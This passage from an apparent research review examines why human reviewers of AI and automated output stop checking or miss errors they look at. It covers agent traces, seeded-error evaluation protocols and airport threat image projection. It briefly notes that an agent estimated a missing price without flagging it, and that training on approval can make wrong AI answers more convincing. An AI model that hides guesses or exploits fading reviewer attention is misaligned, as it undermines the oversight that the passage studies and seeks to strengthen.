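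In the main session, the aid missed a fault for the first time after nine correct alarms. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures. The difference is very large, though each group had only about a dozen people. After two more correct alarms, the aid missed another fault, which 22% of the warning-only group and 18% of the other group overlooked. Experiencing one real failure seems to have made the warning-only group check the aid more than the warning alone had.

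The experience did not make the students more thorough in the other part of their job, verifying the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarize, found the reverse. Trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that failures might occur. But they did not monitor the system any more closely when the aid gave no alarm, so they were no better prepared for the aid to miss a fault.

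*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. These results further qualify that conclusion, because letting trainees experience a failure does seem to help, but only against failures of the same kind.

If the same is true of AI text, a reader who discovers an invented reference will start checking references but keep accepting figures unchecked. In interviews before Dissanayake and colleagues' main experiment, one chatbot user said that an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". The user described this as a reminder to verify things in general, but the older experiments give some reason to expect a narrower change.

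Specific checking can be sensible. If an AI is bad at references and good at arithmetic, a reviewer should spend more time on the references. Focusing this way becomes a problem when the obvious errors are of one kind and the subtle ones of another, because the reviewer learns to check for the obvious kind and may miss the subtle ones.

### When nothing reveals the error

In the studies so far, people noticed the failures or the experimenters pointed them out. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, studied what happens when an AI becomes unreliable without any signal that it has. They had 917 people answer questions about news videos in three rounds. Some could only watch the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had access to them. For part of the second group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and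 then gave plausible but wrong answers in the third.

A few people became more careful. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video for 15.7% of questions when it was misleading, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. With longer videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%. In the misleading round, people still gave 45% of their short-video answers without watching the part that contained the answer, although each video lasted less than a minute.

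In the misleading round, people who answered without watching the relevant part of the video were right only about 20% of the time. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 with or without an assistant, and whether or not the assistant was misleading.

The time people took also suggests that some grew suspicious. In the third round with short videos, compared with people who had no assistant, those with the helpful assistant finished about 15% faster on average, while those with the misleading one took slightly longer.

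Checking that has faded may not recover on its own, because an error can restore it only if the reviewer finds out about the error, and a reviewer who has stopped checking will miss most subtle ones. Møller and colleagues did not tell participants about the wrong answers until the study was over, so the experiment can't show how many would have gone back to the videos if they had known.

### Leaving instead of checking

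Some well-known research seems to suggest the opposite, that people react too strongly to a machine's errors. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could bet on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. In the first, 361 people used business students' application data to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

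People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Seeing their own, larger errors did not make them significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but they still tended to avoid it. Dietvorst and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*.

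Algorithm aversion and complacency can both be real, because the aversion experiments measured whether people chose to use a model, not how closely they checked it. Participants had to use the model for every paid forecast or for none, and they had nothing to check a forecast against until the true result came in. The studies show that visible errors reduce trust and use, but not whether people who keep using a system check it more.

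The errors were also obvious, because the researchers showed the right answer beside each forecast. People reviewing AI output seldom have the right answer to compare it with. The same person might stop using a weather model after a week of visibly wrong forecasts but keep using a chatbot whose errors they never notice.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Users can nearly always edit an AI draft, so aversion to AI writing may be weaker than the forecasting studies suggest, although people can edit a draft without checking it for errors.

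Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how the number of errors affects the use of a generative AI tool. They showed 577 people the tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

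| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try if the tool keeps up its record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the tool's success rate multiplied by 50 cents. People who saw more errors bid less, but their bids fell by only 6 cents, when the tool's record justified a fall of 20. Bids after a single error may have been low because participants had to write their own prompts and expected to do worse than the demonstration, rather than because the error made them averse to the tool. Everyone saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show how much the first error lowers bids.

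It made little difference which diagrams the tool got wrong. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, which was not a statistically significant difference. The AI errors that look most foolish to people may therefore not affect use much more than other errors do.

Using AI less can reduce harm for a while even if review doesn't improve. Suppose a team produces 100 AI drafts a month, 10 of them contain an error, and reviewers catch half, so five errors get through. After an embarrassing mistake, the team halves its use of AI but checks the remaining drafts no more carefully. Now only two or three errors get through each month. The team might think its reviewers have become more careful, but five errors a month will get through again once it goes back to 100 drafts.

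## Do reviewers fail to look, or fail to see?

Suppose an editor finds an invented quotation in an AI draft, tries to check every quotation from then on, and still publishes another false one. The editor may have skipped that source, or may have opened it and not noticed that the quotation was missing. An editor who skips sources may need more time or a stronger incentive, while one who overlooks a mismatch needs clearer evidence or more skill.

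Leaving aside lucky guesses, the catch rate depends on both:

catch rate = share of errors whose evidence the reviewer looks at × share of those that the reviewer recognizes.

Suppose a reviewer recognizes 80% of errors when they look at the evidence. If they look at the evidence for 60% of errors, they catch 48 in 100, and 40 of the 52 they miss are failures to look. If they look at the evidence for 95%, they catch 76, and 19 of the 24 they miss are failures to see, although their recognition rate is still 80%. Whether reviewers mostly fail to look or fail to see therefore depends partly on how diligent they are.

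### Recording where people look

Eye trackers record *fixations*, when the eye rests on one spot, and *saccades*, the jumps between them. Long jumps suggest that a reader is skipping. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, but people had written all the code. Each passage had the label for some participants but not for others.

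Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at labeled passages when the code was more complex, but each jump of their eyes covered roughly the same distance as in simpler code. They seem to have looked longer without reading more closely. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't measure how many the participants found. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. That result is hard to interpret, because people may keep looking at a bug after they notice it.

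Computer logs show what people open, copy and skip. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people a chatbot with planted misinformation to use for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. Those who let more of the misinformation into their final answers tended to skip careful reading of the task and copy whole sections at once, which suggests that they weren't looking. But some of them hesitated and checked by asking the same chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the false answer.

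A log can't show whether someone took in what they opened, but brain recordings give a clue. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the electrical brain activity of 27 people as they read AI text. Their brain responses to false and accurate words differed only when they recognized the error. This suggests that readers who missed an error never noticed a conflict, rather than noticing one and dismissing it. They may have lacked the knowledge or attention to notice it.

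### Opening every reading and missing the fault

The best evidence that people can look without seeing comes from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, which combines logs, timing and questions about what people saw. In its spacecraft simulation, described in the previous section, engineering students could open readings to confirm an automated aid's diagnosis. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis.

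In the first of two experiments, the aid gave 42 students 18 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one. Eighteen of the students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault wasn't unusually hard to diagnose, since 13 of 14 students working without the aid got it right.

Of the 18 students who followed the aid, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject its diagnosis. While the aid was still reliable, the students who later missed the error spent as long on each reading as those who later caught it. When the readings contradicted the aid, only the students who caught the error slowed down. They may have slowed down because they had noticed something, so telling reviewers to take longer wouldn't necessarily help.

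The 11 students might also have seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway. The researchers tested this in their second experiment, described in the previous section, which had 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid.

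| What the 11 students did | Number |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four who couldn't report the readings remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, as the aid's diagnosis implied, but the screen had shown a much lower flow. By comparison, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis couldn't recall all the readings they had checked.

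Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something even though their eyes rest on it. The students still went through the checks but had stopped paying attention to the results. Alternatively, they may have taken in the reading, accepted the diagnosis and then misremembered the reading to fit. The questions came immediately afterwards, which makes this less likely, but four people are too few to settle the matter.

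Across the two experiments, 16 of 29 misses followed a complete check. In earlier experiments with the same simulation, most students who followed a wrong diagnosis had not opened everything they needed. The students in the two later experiments may have been more diligent. They opened more than 90% of the necessary readings on average, which left few chances to miss an error by failing to look.

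### Long traces, small errors

Someone reviewing an AI agent's work usually has far more to look at than a few readings. The interface shows a *trace*, a record of the agent's plan, actions and reasons, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, a system that operates a web browser for the user.

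In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed.

Participants found the traces wordy and repetitive, and several looked only at the final answer unless something seemed odd. But some participants who did look still missed errors. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it without checking the cart, which contained two.

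The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so some of this gap may be due to differences in how hard the errors were to find. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can carry out a step badly even when its plan is sensible, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than how well each step was done.

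For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, four with each display, and half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
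| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when participants caught the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average time when participants missed it | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Average confidence when participants missed it (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new display. Their accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two fewer correct answers. Measured in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), the effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94. People found errors faster (−0.65, from −1.54 to 0.12), though this could be chance. They were also more confident when they missed an error (0.85, from 0.01 to 1.88). One possible reason is that the display put a green check mark beside every requirement the trace recorded as complete, even if the agent hadn't completed it.

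Participants spent about as long on the errors they missed as on those they caught, so many of the misses probably weren't due to lack of effort. This evidence is limited, because a soft cap of five minutes per answer would have evened out the times, and total time doesn't show where people looked. They often checked the arithmetic, or whether the text matched the screenshots, and missed an error elsewhere in the task. Like the programmers who reran a supplied example, they were checking things that couldn't reveal the error.

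### Having to justify the decision

If people miss errors because they don't look, holding them accountable for checking should help. Le and Kunz (2026) argue in *When humans stop thinking* that a lack of such accountability is the main cause of unchecked AI output. They ran six experiments in which 1,370 people acted as employees reviewing AI-written material.

In the first experiment, participants reviewed four social media posts for a clothing shop. Some read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts. Two of the posts contradicted facts everyone had received, for instance by announcing that the shop was open around the clock.

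In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency. Each one-point drop in accountability went with a rise of 0.14 to 0.32 points in complacency. The relationship is modest. The basic statistical models, some of which included other factors, explained 4% to 15% of the differences in complacency.

More complacent people were also more likely to approve material with errors. In the first three experiments, each extra point of complacency raised the odds of approval by about 40% to 75%. In the experiment with the shop's posts, complacency wasn't significantly linked to approving the two accurate ones, so complacent people weren't simply more likely to approve everything.

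It is less clear that making people accountable prevents errors. In those three experiments, accountability had no significant direct link with approving wrong material. Le and Kunz found only an indirect link through complacency, with a one-point drop in accountability raising the odds of approving wrong material by roughly 10% to 17%. These calculations also use how accountable people felt, not which instructions they received, and conscientious people may feel more accountable and check more carefully whatever their manager says. In the first experiment, the stricter instructions raised average felt accountability only from 5.6 to 6.1, which would lower complacency by about 0.13 points at the rate found in that experiment.

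Accountability mattered most when the task was complex and the workload heavy. What people were accountable for seems to matter too. In the last experiment, complacent people were more inclined to use a faulty AI-written letter if their employer judged them on following procedure, but not if it judged them on results. Requiring reviewers to open every source might therefore make them like the students who opened every reading and took in too little.

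Le and Kunz describe complacency as intentionally neglecting to check, but they don't report whether participants went back to the facts. Someone who reread the opening hours and overlooked the contradiction would have approved the same post as someone who never checked. The experiments are evidence about motivation, but they can't show how many of the misses happened because participants didn't look.

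### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to make people look is to have them answer the question before they see the AI's answer. This is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. Buçinca and colleagues published an influential early test of this technique in 2021. As *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes the result, forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in tasks with a single decision. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people often disliked the versions that worked best.

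Explanations can give people something to check, but checking isn't always worth the effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. This is what the economic view predicts.

Having reviewers reach their own answer before they see the AI's could help with both kinds of failure. It makes them work on the problem and gives them something to compare with the AI's answer, so a disagreement is hard to overlook. The method suits a diagnosis or a single figure better than a twenty-page report, which few reviewers would want to write themselves first. If the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, their agreement is falsely reassuring.

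Later research with language models has produced mixed results:

- *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested three forcing functions on AI text, some of it containing invented information. One of them showed people the source document before the rest of the task. *Who Does What?* (2026) appears to cite this study as evidence that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.
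- In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays with a language model available at different stages. With enough time, those who worked alone first did best among the people with access to the model. Under time pressure, those who had it from the start did best. The measure was the quality of the essays, not the number of AI errors people caught.
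- Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Participants thought that questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful, but these worked less well. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better than asking neither.

Participants in the last of these experiments didn't have to produce their own answer first. The questions about assumptions may have worked because they directed attention to where an error could be, which a general instruction to think harder doesn't do.

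### What experts see

Expertise should help people recognize errors more than it makes them look for errors. Evidence on this for AI review is thin. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online crowd workers answered questions about tutoring with an AI's suggestion beside them. When the suggestion was wrong, the tutors still answered incorrectly 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the crowd workers. We can't tell whether the tutors misjudged the material or relied on the AI's suggestion without studying the material.

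Research on pilots suggests that experts also know better where to look. Manzey and colleagues cite a study in which experts paid more attention to the relevant instruments when something had failed, and pilots who did so made more accurate decisions. But they cite another study, done in a simulator, in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still misjudged which mode the autopilot was in.

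Experience may matter little when people can recognize an error without special knowledge. In one of the accountability experiments, 160 retail workers reviewed an AI summary of customer comments. The summary praised a shop's color options, which no customer had mentioned. Anyone could have found this error by comparing the summary with the comments, and years of retail experience were not significantly linked to complacency or to approving the summary.

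### Which errors people look at and still miss

When a single lookup would expose an error, reviewers probably miss it mostly because they don't look. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, people with a misleading assistant often answered without watching the relevant part of even a short video. Reviewers will probably look even less when errors are rare, since people search less of an image when targets are rare. Motivation may help in these cases if people have some way to check, which they lacked in the film-question experiments.

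Failures to see matter more when the evidence is already in front of the reviewer. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most errors such as swapped digits but missed most errors that required knowing the reporting rules. They had the source tables in both cases, so most of that gap probably reflects what they could recognize. In the Moses illusion, people also miss an error in front of them, but they have the knowledge to catch it and don't use it. They presumably read the wrong name, since the question is so short, and paying them for accuracy helped only slightly.

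Missed errors in code and in agents' work often fall between failing to look and failing to see, because people check but look in the wrong place. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 36 of those cases they had never produced evidence that would reveal the problem.

| Kind of error | Most likely failure | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure or quotation that one lookup would expose | Not looking | Accountability, easier access to sources |
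| Contradiction in evidence that the reviewer opens routinely | Looking without seeing | Deciding before seeing the AI's answer |
| Error that requires specialist knowledge | Not recognizing it | A reviewer with that knowledge |
| False assumption in code or an agent's work | Looking in the wrong place | Questions about assumptions, specific tests |

These are judgments based on different tasks and often small samples, since no study has compared all four kinds of error with the same reviewers. The balance may also change as AI develops. Training AI systems on human approval can make their wrong answers more convincing, so even diligent reviewers would look at more errors without seeing them.

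## How to design evaluations when reviewers' attention fades

If reviewers' attention fades during an evaluation, they report fewer errors and the AI seems to improve. Experimenters can measure the fading by planting errors, but the result depends on how long the test lasts and where they place the errors.

### Better AI, later errors

Suppose each output contains an error with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the first 50 outputs are all correct is then (1 − q)^50.

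| Error rate | No error in the first 20 outputs | No error in the first 50 outputs | Output by which a first error becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | 7th |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 69th |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 693rd |

Reviewers of the worst AI in the table nearly always encounter an error while they are fresh, but reviewers of the best one usually get through 50 outputs, and often several hundred, before they encounter one. If reviewers check less over a run of good outputs, they will be less prepared for a better AI's errors.

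The rates at which AI models invent software packages fall between the rates in the first two rows. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five models named packages that don't exist in 2.15% to 3.39% of their answers. At those rates, the chance of 50 answers in a row without an invented package is between 18% and 34%. The model with the lowest rate refused almost a third of the requests, which left it fewer chances to invent anything.

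Errors can also come in clusters, which makes runs of correct outputs longer. In *HalluHard* (2026), GPT-5.2 repeated 20% of the incorrect references from its first answer later in the conversation, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 4%. If an AI with a 1% error rate made its errors in batches of five, a batch would begin about once in 500 outputs. The chance that the first 50 outputs are all correct would rise from 61% to about 90%.

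### Why a short test misleads

Assume that reviewers catch 17% of errors in the first 50 outputs and 5% after that. These are the early and late rates from Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, but the sudden drop at output 50 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the shape of the decline. A test with 20 outputs would report a catch rate of 17%. Over 500 outputs, with errors spread evenly, the average would be

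(50 × 17% + 450 × 5%) / 500 = 6.2%.

This gap greatly affects any estimate of the AI's error rate that relies on the catch rate. If reviewers find three errors in the 500 outputs, a catch rate of 17% implies about 18 errors in total, or an error rate of 3.5%. A catch rate of 6.2% implies about 48 errors, or 9.7%.

The gap matters less for the share of errors that escape, because these reviewers miss most errors at either rate. The short test would be much further off with better reviewers. If their catch rate started at 90% and fell to 50%, 10% of errors would escape in the short test, but 46% would escape over 500 outputs.

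Fading attention can also spoil a comparison between two AI systems. Suppose reviewers see 50 outputs from one system and then 50 from another, and each system makes errors in 10% of its outputs. On average, the reviewers will find errors in 1.7% of the first system's outputs and 0.5% of the second's, so the second will seem to make less than a third as many errors. Mixing the outputs in random order prevents this.

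### A protocol with seeded errors

A test should last as long as a real review session and contain errors at about the same rate. To avoid comparing careful reviewers with careless ones, the experimenter should randomly choose where each seeded error will appear before the test starts, give everyone the same number of outputs, and include the results of people who quit early.

Each session should contain at most one seeded error, because a reviewer who notices it may be more alert for a while afterwards. Planting a second error whenever a reviewer misses the first would exaggerate the decline in attention. Suppose again that 30% of reviewers catch 45% of errors and the rest catch 5%. Together they catch 17% of the first errors. Careful reviewers make up a smaller share of those who miss the first error, so that group would catch only 13% of the second errors, even if nobody had become less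 careful.

Some sessions should have no seeded error, so the experimenter can count false alarms at each position. These sessions also keep errors about as rare as they are in real use. If a real session has 100 outputs and the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, half of the test sessions should contain an error.

The outputs without planted errors must be correct. If the experimenter used fresh outputs from this AI without auditing them, about 39% of sessions would contain at least one error that nobody had planted. Auditing one set of outputs thoroughly and reusing it with every reviewer takes less work than auditing a new set for each.

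To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 17% from one of 5%, the experimenter needs about 105 seeded errors at each position. Comparing the first and second halves of a 100-output session would therefore take 210 sessions with an error and, in this example, 210 without. If each output takes 30 seconds to review, all 420 sessions would take 350 hours. Detecting a smaller decline, from 17% to 12%, would require about 780 seeded errors at each position.

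The test also needs more sessions as the AI improves. With an error rate of 0.1%, only one session in ten should contain an error, so the same comparison would take 2,100 sessions. Using each reviewer for only one session avoids the need for most of these. Someone who meets a planted error at output 90 has seen 89 correct outputs, whether half of all sessions contain planted errors or a tenth do, so the experimenter can plant errors in most sessions without making them seem common to any reviewer. However, such a test can't show what happens after months of using the same AI.

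Seeded errors should resemble the AI's own mistakes, and the easiest way to do this is to reuse mistakes it has already made. They should include omissions, which every tool missed in Litvak's test of AI peer review. A flag should count as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the seeded error, since people may reject an output for another reason.

Instructions can also affect which errors reviewers catch. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judging AI answers about research papers rarely noticed invented citation details. One noticed only because the AI had gotten that expert's own name wrong. When the experts later used a checklist of error types, these were among the errors they identified most often. A test that gives reviewers such a checklist will probably overstate how much they catch without one.

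### Measuring how long checking lasts

The experimenter can also record what reviewers open, run or recompute to measure how long they keep checking. A simple average is misleading because some people will still be checking when the session ends. Medical researchers use *survival analysis* to handle the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

Suppose ten people review 50 outputs each. Three stop checking, after outputs 5, 12 and 30. One leaves after output 20 while still checking, and the other six check until the end. The three who stopped lasted 16 outputs on average, but that figure ignores the seven who didn't stop. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate survival, uses everyone for as long as they take part. At each stop, it takes the share of the remaining reviewers who carry on, then multiplies these shares:

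9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 = 69%.

The last fraction is 6/7 rather than 7/8 because one person had left by then. The estimated share of reviewers still checking after output 30 is 69%. This estimate will be too high if people tend to leave when they are about to stop checking.

Someone who never checks counts as having stopped at output zero. If four of the ten never checked, the curve would start at 60%, so the method separates people who never start checking from people who start and later stop.

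Other reviewers may never stop. A *cure model*, named after patients whose disease never returns, estimates their share:

S(n) = π + (1 − π) × S₀(n).

Here S(n) is the share of all reviewers still checking after n outputs, π is the share who will never stop, and S₀(n) is the share still checking among those who will stop eventually. The estimate of π is trustworthy only if S(n) stays flat over many outputs. In a 50-output session, someone who would stop at output 200 looks the same as someone who will never stop.

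People may also start checking again, for example after a visible error. A *multi-state model* estimates the chances of switching from checking to not checking and back. Suppose reviewers who are checking have a 4% chance of stopping at each output, and those who have stopped have a 1% chance of resuming. In the long run, they check 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of outputs. An analyst who recorded only the first time each reviewer stopped would conclude that checking eventually disappears.

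The experimenter also has to decide what counts as stopping. Someone who checks one output in five at random will skip the next ten about 11% of the time, so a run of ten unchecked outputs is weak evidence that they have stopped. Seeded errors are still necessary to test whether people catch mistakes, because the records show only whether they looked.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have long used seeded errors in routine work. In *threat image projection*, a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

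In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The fakes appeared in 2.9% of bags. Screeners who caught more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose catch rate for fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

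However, screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the fakes. A catch rate for seeded errors may therefore be useful for comparing reviewers or tracking them over time, but it may overstate how many real errors they catch.

Measuring individuals takes many fakes. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison, if the fakes were hard enough. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a higher standard of reliability, which took 214 fakes on average. A firm that planted errors in 2.9% of AI outputs would need about 7,400 outputs per reviewer to reach 214, or about 15 weeks of work at 100 outputs a day. The exact number of fakes needed would depend on how much the firm's reviewers differed.

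It is less clear whether threat image projection makes screeners better at finding real threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives reasons to expect that it would. Fakes make targets more common, which should counter the prevalence effect, and they give screeners regular feedback that they would otherwise seldom receive. The average catch rate did rise over the four years, but the screeners may have come to recognize the stored images, and there was no comparison group working without fakes.

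Some fakes are easy to recognize. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 of these images, with and without the fake threat. About one image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimate that without such misaligned images, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The difference is small, but seeded errors in text could be much easier to spot if, for example, a person wrote them in a different style from the AI.

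Using the airports' method for AI review raises a few further problems. A company that plants errors only during an evaluation will measure unusually alert reviewers, whose catch rate may fall when the planting stops. Reviewers may also relax when they learn that something they flagged wasn't a planted error. Buser and colleagues warn of the same reaction among screeners, who may assume a bag is safe once the system says it contains no fake. Planted errors also carry a risk that fake bombs don't, because an error planted in a client report could reach the client unless the company removes it after review.

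### Where errors fall in long texts

If reviewers read the beginning of a document more carefully than the end, the share of errors they catch depends on where the errors are. Suppose they catch 60% of errors in the first half and 30% in the second. They will catch 45% overall if errors are evenly spread, but 39% if seven in ten fall in the second half. A test with all its seeded errors in the first half would give a catch rate of 60%.

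In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found more errors near the end of AI summaries. They split each summary into fifths and used software to score how well the source supported each statement, from 0 to 1. In long summaries by Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, the average score fell from about 0.75 in the first fifth to 0.62 in the last. Scores for human-written summaries dipped in the middle but recovered by the end, so the decline isn't simply a feature of summaries. But another small model, Mistral, scored slightly higher at the end than at the beginning.

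Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found a different pattern in biographies by GPT-4o, where 97% of the facts in the first sentence were correct, compared with 91% in the rest. Someone who judges a biography by its opening therefore sees the most accurate part. Longer biographies were also less accurate overall, with 94.5% of facts correct at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. An error in the first sentence had little effect on later sentences, so the main reason seems to be that the model ran out of facts it knew well.

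These models are old, and newer studies disagree. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that models were more accurate early in a long answer than later. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic increase in errors towards the end. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), contradictions in AI fiction tended to appear later than the facts they contradicted, partly because the researchers treated the earlier statement as the true one. Such errors are hard to catch because the conflicting passages can be far apart. When a story contradicted itself about geography, the gap averaged almost a third of the story's length.

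An AI agent's early mistake may become visible only much later. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the median run, the original mistake came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A test that plants errors only in an agent's final answer therefore can't show whether reviewers can catch a mistake while there is still time to fix it.

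The location of errors varies by model and task, so an experimenter should first find out where the AI under review makes them. An experimenter who also seeds errors throughout the document and reports the catch rate for each part can recalculate the overall rate if a new model's errors fall elsewhere.

### Comparing remedies

If an evaluation shows that checking fades, there are several ways to respond.

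| Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Check a random sample thoroughly | Most outputs get no review | Errors fall outside the sample |
| Rotate reviewers | Handovers and lost familiarity | New reviewers trust the AI just as much |
| Provide sources and tests | Building and maintaining them | Reviewers take a citation or a passed test as proof |
| Add an automated reviewer | Computing costs and false alarms | People rely on it, and it misses the same errors |

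Sampling is better for measuring errors than for catching them. Suppose a team has 500 minutes to review 500 outputs. It could spend one minute on each output or 15 minutes on each of 33. In Lijo's model, if an error takes five minutes on average to find, the quick reviews catch 18% of all errors and the thorough ones about 6%. But the thorough reviews find 95% of the errors in the sample, so they give a better estimate of the AI's error rate. The estimate takes time to build up, because a sample of 33 contains no errors 72% of the time if the error rate is 1%. Sampling is unsuitable for an agent's irreversible actions, which need review before they happen.

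Rotation is most useful when people are tired. European rules require airport screeners to stop examining X-ray images after 20 minutes, but that limit doesn't come from research on X-ray screening. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time over four months. The screeners' catch rate for fake threats fell during a session only when they processed images quickly. In an earlier study described in the same paper, busy screeners' catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline over an hour of a simulated task, with or without breaks.

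*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that experts reading mammograms mostly did better as they went through a batch. One likely reason is that a mammogram, like a document, stays on the screen for as long as the reader needs. Replacing a reviewer who has just settled into a batch might therefore make the review worse.

Rotating reviewers also brings in people who haven't seen the AI do well for weeks. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests rotating reviews among teams and occasionally using outside experts. In the 500-output example, a new reviewer every 50 outputs would raise the average catch rate from 6.2% to only 17%, even if each newcomer started at the early rate. Newcomers may also know too little about the work to recognize an error, or may already trust AI from using it elsewhere.

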